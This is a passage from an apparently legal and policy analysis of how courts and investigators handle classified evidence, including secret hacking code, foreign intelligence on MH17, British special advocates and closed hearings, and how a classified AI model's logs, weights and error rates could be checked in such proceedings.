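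The government's expert, Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, testified that he had not reviewed the server software or the code used to get into the computers. The next day Fieman argued that Levine's knowledge of the entry code came from an FBI agent who had never seen it either. The court's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing Continued* (2016) records him comparing this to "an elaborate game of telephone". Fieman was arguing for his client, but Levine's own testimony confirms the most important point, that he had not reviewed the code himself.

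Bryan nevertheless ruled for the government on 30 November. He still thought the code was "material", meaning it could help the defence prepare, even by ruling out a line of argument. But the code was now classified, so the defence also had to show that it was "relevant and helpful". Bryan found that Tippens had not shown this. Tippens had no evidence of an intruder, his experts had not yet examined his devices, and the government said the parts it had disclosed were enough to test his theory.

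Tippens tried again, arguing that a browser update might have closed the security hole the FBI had used, in which case the secret was no longer worth keeping. Bryan replied that the code was still classified and that a court had no power to change this.

The trial began on 13 March 2017. Days earlier, WikiLeaks had published documents that, according to Tippens, showed the government could break into a computer without leaving a trace. If so, a clean forensic examination could not rule out tampering with his machine. Prosecutors objected that the documents were classified and that Tippens had produced them too late. Bryan excluded them because they were classified. The defence then asked him to apply the Act's sanctions, and he dismissed two of the three charges, those for receiving and for transporting illegal images.

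Bryan gave his reasons in the *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification of This Court's Order* (2017). The two charges relied partly on file timestamps, and prosecutors had said repeatedly that the computer showed no sign of an intruder. Withholding the code and the leaked documents prevented Tippens from challenging that. Bryan also said the government "may have misstated" how the code related to the intruder theory. He said his November ruling was correct on the information he had then, but its assumptions had since "been eroded".

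Bryan convicted Tippens of possession and sentenced him to six months in custody. In *Defendant-Appellant's Opening Brief* (2017), Fieman and Zarky challenged the search warrants and the FBI's conduct in running the site, but not the secrecy of the code. The government had dropped Michaud's case before any appeal ruling, so the appeals court did not decide in either case whether Bryan had been right to let prosecutors withhold the code.

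The outcome was probably fair to Tippens, whose evidence of an intruder was "meager" in Bryan's words. But he got it largely by luck. The 2016 private review had not exposed the weakness in the government's assurances, and Bryan began to doubt them only after documents leaked in the week before the trial.

Classification also made a large difference. The same judge had found the same code important to the defence in both cases, but Tippens had to meet a stricter test once it was classified. The record does not show whether the government classified the code to trigger that test, but an agency that had lost one such case would have a reason to do so. Not every judge was as receptive as Bryan. According to Midpage's *United States v. Matish*, a federal court in Virginia found that the defendant in another Playpen case had not even shown that the full code was material.

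### The American claim about MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Three days later the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said the United States had detected a launch and the trajectory led to the aircraft. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later told Dutch prosecutors in writing that an SA-11, the NATO name for a Buk missile, had been launched about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne.

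The United States provided no images. It has early-warning systems that detect missile launches. Their existence is public, but how they work is classified. Dutch prosecutors accepted this, reasoning that an enemy who understood such a system could evade it.

When a Dutch intelligence service wants to pass information to prosecutors, it sends them an official report, which a designated prosecutor can check against the service's secret files. Wolffenbuttel (2021) explains in *MH-17 Trial* that Dutch law entitles that prosecutor to see everything necessary to judge whether the report is accurate. The MH17 statement came from the United States, so the Dutch had no such right, but the Americans allowed a similar check as an exception.

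The national public prosecutor for counterterrorism and intelligence matters travelled to the United States, where several officials briefed him. He read classified and unclassified documents and concluded that they supported the statement. But the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* acknowledges that the Americans did not show him all the underlying research and metadata. The prosecution told the court to take this into account when weighing the statement.

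### How the court treated the secret material

The trial of four men, none of whom attended, opened in March 2020. Free Russia Forum's *US may have photos of MH17 missile* (2020) reports that Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite expert, had said the United States held classified images allegedly showing the launch and had shared them with Dutch intelligence. The presiding judge, Hendrik Steenhuis, soon asked about this claim and whether prosecutors would add the images to the case file.

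Prosecutors described the American statement and the check on it in June. Lawyers for one of the accused, Oleg Pulatov, asked to question Stolworthy, an official from the American intelligence office, about the statement. Steenhuis asked whether the Netherlands had requested satellite images from the United States since 2016, and it had not. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 3 July 2020* (2020) records that the court ordered a new request. The court postponed its decision on whether the lawyers could question Stolworthy until the results were in. By February 2021 the Americans had responded, but the request was still incomplete.

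After the verdict, Russia's foreign ministry said that Washington had refused the judges' requests, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2022). Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, none of the satellite images of the launch site that the court described showed the launch itself. They came from 16, 20 and 21 July, the dates for which a commercial supplier had usable pictures.

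The court delivered its judgment on 17 November 2022. It convicted three of the men and acquitted Pulatov. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) lists the evidence that a Buk missile came from a field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne:

- Photographs from two towns showed a smoke trail, and lines drawn from them crossed close to the field.
- A protected witness, M58, had seen the missile rise and then a launcher with one missile missing.
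- The commercial satellite images showed that a dark patch and wide tracks had appeared in the field between 16 and 20 July.
- Intercepted phone calls, mast data, photographs and videos traced the launcher's route.
- Investigators had found a bow-tie-shaped fragment, typical of one type of Buk warhead, in the body of a crew member.

The American statement is not on the list. The court reached the same conclusion, but the public evidence was strong enough on its own, so the statement seems to have carried little or no weight.

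The judges treated M58 very differently. They kept his identity from the public, but Pulatov's lawyers questioned him for several days, and the court checked his account against other evidence. It relied on him for the launch itself but gave little weight to his memory of exact times and distances. Nobody could test evidence from an unnamed sensor in the same way.

Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had calculated a different launch site. The court gave this calculation no weight because neither the judges nor other experts could follow and reproduce the method. The court did not say that it had applied this standard to the American statement, which would also have failed it.

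Wolffenbuttel argues that if the defence cannot test foreign intelligence, courts should use it only as a lead towards other evidence. International criminal tribunals have similar rules. He had been an apprentice at the firm that defended Pulatov, so he was not neutral, but the judgment is consistent with his view. A drawback of his approach is that courts may give a true claim no weight if investigators can find no public evidence to support it.

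The open evidence was also too limited to establish what the launcher's crew did, who gave the order to fire, or why. The court could still convict the men for their part in bringing the weapon to the field, but an inquiry into an AI system's recommendation would usually need to answer those questions.

### EncroChat and the right to comment

In 2020, French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and copied messages from tens of thousands of users. France treated the method as a defence secret but shared the messages with other countries, which used them in prosecutions. A defendant in Germany could read the messages attributed to him without knowing how the police had obtained them.

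A Berlin court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about the use of such evidence. In *M.N.*, decided on 30 April 2024, the EU court ruled that prosecutors could, under certain conditions, request data that another member state already held. It also ruled that national judges must disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

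The ruling leaves national judges to decide what effective comment requires. A defendant can say that a message is not his, or that the police have misread it, without knowing the hacking method. He would need to know more about it to argue that the software had mixed up two phones. Arguments about software error matter more when the evidence is an AI rating. A driver who learns only that a secret model rated him 91 out of 100 for hostility has almost nothing to comment on, so a European judge would have good reason to exclude the rating if the case depended on it.

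### When a summary can replace logs or weights

In the contractor's trial, a summary of the log would be enough if the dispute concerned something the log clearly records. The prosecution could concede that the screen displayed a recommendation to open fire eleven seconds before he accepted it. If the only question is whether he acted reasonably, the jury needs to know what he saw and how his employer had trained him to use the software, but not why the model produced the recommendation, so the weights can stay secret.

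A summary is much weaker when the dispute is about what it leaves out. If the contractor remembers a second warning on the screen but the prosecutors regard it as a routine message, they might omit it from the summary in good faith. A cleared defence lawyer would have to compare the summary with the full log to catch the omission, since a judge who has heard only from the government may not notice that the warning matters.

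An admission of fact can be better for the defence than either document. The government might rather admit that the software had wrongly flagged forty vans that month than release records showing where its sensors were. The contractor could then rely on that fact without having to prove it.

A summary can replace a log but not a model's weights, so the government might offer test results instead. But whoever chooses the tests largely determines the results. Prosecutors might report that in a test of a thousand vehicles, mostly lorries in daylight, the model wrongly flagged 2%. The defence would want to test it on white vans at night. A fair substitute would let the defence choose the vehicles while government technicians ran the model, and the judge could withhold any output that revealed a secret. The defence would also need proof that the technicians had used the weights from the night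 of the shooting.

Tippens's experts could at least examine his computer for traces of the FBI's tool. People rated by an AI system usually own nothing that would hold such traces. The system that rated the electrician in the van, for example, ran entirely on the ministry's machines.

The sanctions in the Act would also work badly in a case like the contractor's. They pressure the government because it wants a conviction. If the accused works for the agency that holds the secret, the agency may be happy to see the case fail. It could refuse to release the log, the judge could dismiss the charge, and the electrician's family would get neither a verdict nor the record.

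### What a cleared person's word is worth

The Dutch prosecutor's check made it unlikely that the American office had invented its claim or had claimed more than its own analysts believed. But he was only comparing one set of documents with another. Without the sensor data, he could not tell whether the analysts had correctly identified a Buk launch, and there is no sign that he had a technical expert with him who could have judged this.

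In the Playpen cases, Bryan saw secret evidence but said he could not follow all the technical detail, while Levine had the expertise but had not seen the disputed code. Michaud's lawyers proposed a cleared defence expert, who would have had both access and expertise.

For a classified model, the gap between reading and testing would be wide under each of the five guarantees.

| Guarantee | What a cleared reader could confirm | What would need a technical test |
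|---|---|---|
| Identity | The log gives the version number that the government claims | Whether the preserved weights match a hash made at installation |
| Integrity | The log shows no obvious sign of editing | Whether the entries match hashes stored elsewhere |
| Completeness | The summary omits nothing important from the file | Whether the file has gaps, compared with records from other systems |
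| Reproduction | A government report describes a successful replay | Whether an independent replay gives the same output |
| Explanation | Internal analysts believe the official account | Whether changing the suspected cause changes the output |

A reader without technical help could usefully check for completeness, since finding an omitted warning or an inconvenient email mostly takes patience and full access to the file. Such a reader could do little to verify the government's claims about reproduction.

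The Dutch prosecution told the court what its colleague had not seen, and a cleared reader of AI records should do the same. Such a reader could write "the records support the ministry's account" after an afternoon with a ten-page briefing or after a month with the logs. A judge can weigh that statement properly only if the reader lists the files he opened, the requests the ministry refused and the tests that nobody ran.

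## Special advocates in closed hearings

The Dutch prosecutor who checked the American statement about MH17 worked for the state, and nobody who had read the secret files spoke for the accused. In Britain, that is the job of a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who sees the government's secret evidence and argues for the person who is not allowed to see it. In a closed material procedure, the court hears this evidence with the advocate present, but without that person or their own lawyers. This lets the judge rule on evidence that would otherwise be unusable. But the person may lose without learning why, and can barely communicate with the advocate after the advocate has read the secret evidence.

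### From deportation cases to lawsuits

Until the 1990s, foreigners facing deportation from Britain on security grounds could take their case only to an advisory panel, without a lawyer and without seeing the evidence. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was not an effective remedy. *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) notes that the court pointed to a closed procedure in Canada that appeared to offer better control. Britain responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears secret evidence with a special advocate present.

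In ordinary lawsuits, by contrast, a minister could claim public interest immunity for a secret document, and if the judge agreed, neither side could use it. When former Guantánamo prisoners sued the security services, the government asked to present its secret evidence in a closed hearing instead. The UK Supreme Court refused in 2011, in *Al Rawi v Security Service*, because only Parliament could authorise such a change. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* then authorised closed hearings for civil cases in the higher courts, but not for criminal trials or inquests.

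Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He explains that ministers wanted to stop paying to settle claims they might have defeated with secret evidence. The old rule could also hurt claimants by excluding a document that proved official misconduct. A British court could now read a secret accident report like the one in *Reynolds*, with a special advocate arguing for the widows.

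### How a closed hearing works

Suppose a pharmacist from Leeds flies to Istanbul four times in a year to see her sister. A classified model compares travel, phone and payment records and rates her as a probable courier for a banned group. An officer accepts the rating, and the Home Secretary cancels her passport. The letter she receives mentions national security and gives no details, so she asks the High Court to review the decision.

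The Home Secretary first applies for a declaration that the case may involve closed material. The judge must find that the case would otherwise require the government to disclose something damaging to national security, and that a declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The government need not show the judge all its secret evidence at this stage.

The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, appoints the special advocate. The pharmacist's solicitors can ask for a particular barrister. Officials then run a "taint check" to see whether that barrister knows secrets from an earlier case and might accidentally reveal one to the pharmacist.

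The advocate can speak freely with the pharmacist until the government serves the secret material. Their conversations are difficult because the pharmacist does not know the case against her, or that a model rated her. A careful advocate would ask about every trip, who paid for it, who travelled with her and who else uses her phone, since there may be no later chance.

After reading the secret material, the advocate needs the court's permission for almost any message to the pharmacist or her solicitors. The government sees the proposed wording and can object to it. The pharmacist can still write to the advocate, who is allowed to do little more than acknowledge the letter. Under an informal arrangement, a government team outside the litigation clears some messages confidentially, which has eased the restriction a little. If there are two advocates, the government may serve the material on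 only one so that the other can keep talking to the pharmacist, but the two advocates cannot discuss what is in it.

Much of the advocate's work is getting material out of the closed part of the case. The advocate lists the passages that the pharmacist could safely see, the government replies to each, and the judge decides those still in dispute. If disclosing a passage would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold it, but must also consider ordering a summary, known as a gist. If the judge refuses permission, the government can still withhold the passage, but the judge can then stop it from relying on the point or require it to make a concession. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after such a refusal.

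In the closed sessions, the advocate can cross-examine officials and call witnesses. The judge then writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that only the government and the advocate receive. The pharmacist may read in the open judgment that she lost for reasons given in the closed one.

### What the excluded person must be told

The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for disclosure in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court held that a special advocate could do little for a detainee who did not know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. It found the procedure unfair to four of the men. In two of those cases, the government had disclosed evidence about money, such as large sums passing through a bank account, but had kept secret the evidence linking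 the money to terrorism, so the men could not answer the accusation. Other detainees had received dates and places of alleged meetings with named suspects, which the court thought was enough.

A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The case concerned control orders, which restricted where suspects could live, whom they could meet and when they could go out. The judges held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers effectively, even if the sources and the detailed evidence stay secret. General assertions are not enough if the case depends solely or decisively on closed material. The judges also rejected the idea that a hearing is fair whenever the judge feels sure the suspect would have had no answer. A judge who has heard only one side's explanation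 of a bank transfer or a flight is poorly placed to know whether the suspect could have explained it differently.

The minimum can override national security. If the government will not disclose enough, it must stop relying on the secret evidence and may lose the case. But the Supreme Court declined to apply the minimum to an employee's security vetting in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), and according to Ouseley, courts have commonly found that it does not apply when the excluded person brought the claim. Because the pharmacist brought her claim, she might receive less information than if the Home Secretary had used the same rating to restrict her movements at home.

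### Canada's version

In Canadian deportation cases, a judge used to examine secret evidence alone, with no special advocate. Adil Charkaoui, a permanent resident whom the government accused of links to terrorism, challenged this procedure. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled it unfair because nobody tested the evidence on Charkaoui's behalf and a judge could not make up for that. The court cited Britain's special advocates as one possible alternative and gave Parliament a year to change the law. Canada's special advocates began work in 2008.

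In a second *Charkaoui* judgment that year, the court held that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had to keep its original interview notes. The service had been destroying them and keeping only summaries. By the same reasoning, an agency that uses a model to accuse someone should keep the model's inputs and logs as well as the officer's note of the result.

The court upheld the new system in *Canada v Harkat* (2014), but said the accused person must receive an "incompressible minimum" of information. If the minister cannot provide it without harming national security, he or she must withdraw the evidence, even if that ends the case. The court also said judges should be sceptical of government claims of secrecy and generous in allowing special advocates to communicate with the people they represent. Canada's minimum is close to the one in *AF (No 3)*, but it covers all cases under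 this deportation procedure, whereas the British minimum depends on the type of claim.

In *Harkat*, the service had destroyed recordings of intercepted calls, but the court still allowed the government to use its summaries because it thought the loss had not seriously harmed Mohamed Harkat's defence. A special advocate could face the same result if an agency kept a model's rating but deleted the records behind it.

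### The Ouseley review and the advocates' complaints

British courts received 54 applications for closed material procedures in the Act's first five years, to June 2018. Thirty-five were in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland, where many concerned alleged informants and old killings. Judges refused very few, and they have never revoked a declaration after reviewing it. Of the 19 challenges to government decisions in England and Wales, 11 concerned cancelled passports or refused travel documents, so the pharmacist's claim would be fairly typical.

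Ouseley concluded that the Act was broadly doing what Parliament intended. His best example is the case that campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won against the government in the Court of Appeal. He found that their success depended on closed material. Under the old rule, the judges would almost certainly never have seen it.

The evidence on damages claims is weaker, although these claims had been the main argument for the Act. The government had not defended any of them to trial, and many ended in confidential settlements. Ouseley thought the settlements were probably better informed than before, since the government and the special advocates had both seen the secret evidence. But officials routinely objected to advocates attending settlement talks, so claimants had to decide without that information whether to accept an offer. Ouseley recognised that this was unfair and recommended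 letting the advocates attend.

The advocates were much more critical. In June 2021, UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) announced a joint submission by 33 of them, who together had worked on every case under the Act. They told Ouseley that training had almost stopped during the review period and that their support office was often understaffed. Advocates in Northern Ireland had to travel to remote government premises to read the evidence. The government had promised a searchable database of closed judgments, but Ouseley found only a secure room of paper copies that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used.

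The special advocates' complaint about expert evidence matters most for AI. The rules allow them to call evidence, but they described this power as "largely illusory" and had used it in only one group of cases. Ouseley recorded the point without making a recommendation. A barrister can test an informer's report by looking for contradictions and questioning the officer who received it, but neither method would show whether a model mistakes innocent travellers for couriers.

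### The government's reply and later cases

The UK government replied on 29 May 2024, eighteen months after publishing the review. *Closed material procedure* (2024) promised two databases of closed judgments, an office for special advocates in Belfast and clearer rules on communication. The government refused to let advocates into settlement talks, arguing that these concern open matters and take place in insecure rooms. It also insisted on a taint check for every appointment, although Ouseley had thought this unnecessary. The reply does not mention experts.

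Twenty-five special advocates told the Attorney General on 15 April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed the defects. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and their pay scale had not changed since 2001. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) described his "profound disappointment" with the government's reply. He is one of the longest-serving special advocates and was campaigning for more resources, but Ouseley, who had no such stake, had also found serious problems with the support advocates received.

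A later scandal showed how hard it can be to check a custodian's evidence using only the custodian's own files. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told judges that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether a certain man was its agent. But an officer had told a BBC journalist that the man was an agent, and the journalist had notes and a recording. In 2025 the High Court criticised MI5's explanations for the false evidence. Green reports in *Spies and judges* that MI5 still avoided prosecution for contempt, because a court held that prosecution would not be in the public interest. A special advocate who had only MI5's account would have struggled to show that it was false.

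Judges sometimes reject a claim of secrecy. Apple and a group of campaigning organisations brought claims over a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to maintain the means of giving the authorities access to data. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming whether Apple had received a notice would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, publicly confirmed in November 2026 that Apple had received one. The US Supreme Court had earlier accepted a secrecy claim in *Zubaydah*, even though the CIA site at issue had been widely reported.

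The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describe a hearing in three parts. One was public, one excluded the campaigners, and one excluded Apple as well. A barrister working for the tribunal argued in support of whoever was excluded. The judges put further details in separate private and closed judgments. If a British ministry refused to confirm that it had used a certain AI model, the Apple decision would help a claimant with strong public evidence, but the claimant would not necessarily learn how the model worked.

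A public inquiry into a case like the van shooting might hold its own closed sessions, and it is less clear who should represent the family in them. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Hearing Transcript Special Advocate 21.07.25* (2025) records a dispute over whether that inquiry, into a 1998 bombing in Northern Ireland, needed special advocates. The inquiry's lawyers said they would pursue the truth in open and closed sessions whatever the chairman decided. An inquiry's lawyers can do much of what a special advocate does, but they also have to consider the interests of the ministry and the officer.

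### The EU ruling on passenger data

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national police units. The units check the records against databases and "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive in June 2022 (case C-817/19).

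The court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weight, without human intervention or review, so the directive does not allow police units to use such systems for this purpose. The court added that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a traveller. An officer could not then review the result properly, and the traveller might lose the right to an effective judicial remedy because neither she nor a judge could examine the reason.

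The court also said that the authorities need not show a flagged traveller the criteria while they are still handling her case, but that she must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, the program's operation and all the evidence behind the decision. The traveller must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security.

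That exception is large, and it leads back to something like a closed hearing. The ruling also covers only police use of passenger data under one directive, not intelligence work in general, and it does not bind Britain, which has left the EU. It also does not clearly cover a model whose weights stay fixed after training. The developers of the pharmacist's model could argue that it does not change by itself. Her lawyers could reply that a fixed model may be just as hard to understand, and that the court's concern about remedies applies equally.

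### Questions for the pharmacist's advocate

The advocate can ask the government about the model during disclosure and question its witnesses in the closed sessions. A barrister could check some of the answers against the file, but checking others would require a technical expert with a security clearance and access to the model.

| Subject | Question | Who could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which version rated her, and when did officials install it? | The advocate, from installation records |
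| Version | Is the model that officials have preserved the same one? | An expert, by comparing hashes |
| Error rates | How many flagged travellers did officers later clear? | The advocate, if anyone kept count |
| Error rates | How often does the model flag innocent people who travel as she does? | An expert, by testing it on such people |
| Inputs | Do the flights, payments and phone records belong to her? | The advocate, using the history she gave at their first meeting |
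| Inputs | Which record raised her rating most? | An expert, by removing records one at a time and rerunning the model |
| Overrides | How often do officers reject a rating, and how long did this officer spend on hers? | The advocate, from case notes and logs |
| Overrides | What did the officer's screen show about the model's uncertainty? | The advocate from a saved image, otherwise an expert who can reconstruct the screen |

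The answers on error rates need particular care. Suppose the model screens ten million travellers, of whom 100 are couriers. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent traveller in a thousand. Officials could truthfully say that the model is right about 99.9% of innocent people. But it would flag about 10,000 innocent travellers along with the 90 couriers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged travellers would be a courier. Real systems may do better, but in the passenger-data case, the EU court noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved to be false matches when officers reviewed them.

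The advocate can use the number of overrides to help judge whether the officer's review was a real safeguard. If officers had rejected three ratings out of 10,000, the advocate could ask how they had missed so many innocent travellers. If they had rejected 9,900, the advocate would want to know why they had kept the pharmacist's rating.

Suppose the file shows that the model gave great weight to a bank card. The same card had paid for two of her flights and for those of a man who carried cash for the group. The government first offers a gist stating only that she is "assessed to have supported a terrorist group abroad". She could deny this but could not answer it. The advocate might propose two sentences instead:

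> The Home Secretary believes you carried cash for a banned group when you flew to Istanbul on 3 March and 19 May 2026, partly because the same bank card paid for your tickets and those of a known courier. An automated system flagged this link, and an officer reviewed it before the Home Secretary cancelled your passport.

This version leaves out the group's name, the courier's identity, the phone data and everything about how the model works. It still lets the pharmacist reply that she bought both tickets from a travel agency in Leeds, which pays for all its customers' flights with one business card. The advocate could then ask how many of the agency's other customers the model had flagged, and an expert could test whether the pharmacist's rating fell when the model ignored the card.

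The government might object that mentioning the card would warn the courier that someone was watching the card. If the judge agreed that this would damage national security, the ordinary rule would let the government leave the card out of the gist and still rely on it. But in proceedings where the *AF (No 3)* minimum applied, if the case against her depended on the card, the government would have to tell her about it or stop using it as evidence.

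## Investigators with security clearances

The pharmacist's special advocate would have needed a technical expert with a security clearance, and British special advocates have almost never called one. Some governments instead give clearances to investigators. US military boards examine crashes of secret aircraft, the EU AI Act will let cleared inspectors read the files of some police and migration systems, and a British commissioner inspects the intelligence agencies year-round. How far an outsider can trust their findings depends on who appoints them, who can withdraw their clearance, whether they understand the technology and who decides what they may publish.

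### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious accident, the US armed forces usually carry out two investigations under rules in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011). The safety investigation is used only to prevent future accidents. The legal investigation, which the Air Force calls an accident investigation, collects evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action, and produces a public report.

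In the imaginary crash in Georgia, a civilian engineer died and a classified model may have shut down a healthy engine. If one of the contractor's programmers remembers the model misreading a temperature sensor during tests, the safety board can promise her confidentiality. She doesn't have to swear an oath, she can speculate, and the Air Force may use her statement only to prevent accidents. The board's analysis, findings and recommendations are also privileged, so the Air Force can refuse to give them to a court.

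*Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) traces this protection to *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). A survivor of a B-25 bomber crash sued the maker of the plane's propeller assemblies and asked for the Air Force's report. An appeals court let the Air Force withhold its deliberations and recommendations, but not its factual findings. In 2015 a federal judge in Florida defended the privilege on practical grounds, saying that investigators have to guess at every possible cause "in a hasty fashion", before they can prove any of them, so that the military can act on all of them quickly. Rosa defends the government in aviation lawsuits, so she is not neutral on whether the privilege is wise, but the rulings are clear enough. The Air Force had used a similar argument about candour in *Reynolds* to withhold an entire accident report, but it now withholds only the safety board's part.

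The legal investigation cannot begin until the safety board has handed over all its unprivileged evidence and released its witnesses. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) normally requires accident board members to leave the board if they see privileged safety information about the crash. The programmer would have to give her account again, this time under oath, and could not mention what she had told the safety board. The privilege doesn't cover documents that existed before the crash, so the accident board could still find the test record if she kept quiet. But it would have to know where to look, because the safety board could not tell it.

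With an AI system, it would often be unclear how much the accident board could receive. The model's logs are factual, but a safety analyst's interpretation of a replay would probably count as privileged analysis. Courts have drawn this line under a related privilege for agency deliberations. After TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island in 1996, a man who suspected a cover-up sued for the investigators' records. According to Rosa, an appeals court ordered the release of the raw radar data but not of an early analysis of it. An outside engineer can work out a flight path from raw radar data, but raw logs from a classified model are less useful to an outsider who cannot run it.

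### What the law makes public

The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, section 2254 of title 10, has governed the legal report since the 1990s and does not apply to safety investigations. It imposes two main duties on the military:

- **Early disclosure.** If someone asks, the military must publish unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information before the final report comes out. This applies only if the material would be releasable with the final report, and if releasing it early would neither hamper the investigators nor compromise national security.
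- **An opinion on the cause.** The final report must give the investigators' opinion of what caused the accident. If the evidence is too weak for that, the report must describe any factors that they believe caused it or substantially contributed to it.

The section does not require the military to publish classified evidence, and it bars courts from treating the investigators' opinion as evidence. The family in Georgia could read that the model probably caused the crash, but would have to prove it in court with other evidence. Congress also lets the defence secretary exempt some routinely collected flight data from freedom of information requests. That exemption might cover a model's performance data if the military stored it in the same system.

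The Air Force's own rules go further than the statute. They require a public report, which the Air Force must post on a website. Board members with clearances may study classified evidence, but the report itself may not contain any. If a classified document is essential to the opinion on the cause, it goes into a separate secret addendum. The public report must disclose that the addendum exists, which is useful because readers at least learn that part of the reasoning is missing. The rule on redactions is less helpful, because board members must redact in white, without any marking, and a reader may not notice a short deletion. The Pentagon's brackets in the Vincennes report were easier to spot.

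An accident board normally has 30 days to do its work. After a fatal or other high-interest accident, the Air Force must be ready to brief the families within 180 days. By comparison, the Pentagon had not released its report on the Minab school strike nine months after the attack.

These rules probably would not have covered that strike anyway. The military defines a mishap as an unplanned event, and the officers responsible for the Minab strike meant to hit the building. The Air Force also exempts enemy action and suspected friendly fire from its accident boards, although the Department of Defense has separate rules for investigating friendly fire. A public report is therefore much more likely if a classified model causes an aircraft to crash than if it helps an officer choose the wrong target.

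These rules appear to be current. The government's official copy of section 2254 dates from August 2025, and the Air Force last amended its 2019 instruction in 2023. A U.S. Air Force supplement for units in Europe and Africa, certified as current in November 2025, still relies on that instruction. The rules are less clear for accidents that also involve civilian investigators.

### Civilian investigators at a military crash

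The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. If a military aircraft collides with a civil one, the NTSB leads the investigation and has first claim on the evidence. It can also compel witnesses to testify, though not to incriminate themselves. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports its public finding, after a one-year investigation, that failures by the Army contributed to the collision. A board appointed by an Army commander would have had less standing to make that finding because it would not have been independent of the Army.

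Not all NTSB staff have security clearances. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019), the military should tell the NTSB what level of clearance its staff need so that the NTSB can assign people who have it. They should also decide whether the classified material is central or incidental to the accident, and share it only with people who have a clearance and a need to know. The NTSB may not publish classified information in its report.

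That 2019 pamphlet is weaker than an older rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004) was an agreement between the Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard, coordinated with the NTSB. It used "must" in requiring military authorities to identify the level of access, whereas the pamphlet uses "should". The pamphlet doesn't state whether it replaces the agreement. It also refers readers to an Air Force instruction on accident boards that the service had replaced five weeks earlier. An NTSB investigator who met resistance over a classified model could reasonably argue that the stricter wording still applied, but logs might disappear during the argument.

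If only military aircraft are involved, the military investigates. It must admit a representative of the transport secretary if, for example, civilian air traffic control may have played a part, and it may invite the NTSB. Even if invited, NTSB staff cannot attend the military safety board's deliberations and do not normally receive its privileged documents. The Georgia crash would therefore remain largely a military matter, even though a civilian died.

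Technical skill is a problem for both bodies. The NTSB has its own engineers and laboratory, but it also relies on manufacturers, which it admits as "parties" to the investigation. They help collect and examine the evidence but do not help decide the cause. The NTSB does not admit representatives of people claiming damages. Rosa cites a warning in a RAND study that a manufacturer facing large losses might try to bias the investigation. In a 2016 case over a business jet crash, the plaintiffs described this concern as "garbage in, garbage out". The judge disagreed and defended the investigators' independence.

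The plaintiffs' worry would be more justified for a classified model. An engineer who distrusts a manufacturer's test of a broken propeller can examine the same metal, but the company that trained a model may be the only one able to explain its training or run it properly. An Air Force accident board may use a contractor's staff as experts only if their help is vital, no reasonable government alternative exists and nothing suggests that the contractor was at fault or had another conflict of interest. When a model is the suspected cause, its developer would probably not meet those conditions. The board would then need government specialists who could run the model without the developer, and few may exist.

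### The AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many that police and migration authorities use. But Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them, so the Act would not cover the checkpoint software that rated the electrician's van.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If the ministry's supplier sold the same software to a border authority to judge whether arriving travellers posed a security risk, the border version would normally be high-risk and covered by the Act. An investigator might learn something about the military version from the border one, depending on how much the supplier had changed the model, but the Act gives no right to examine the military copy for comparison.

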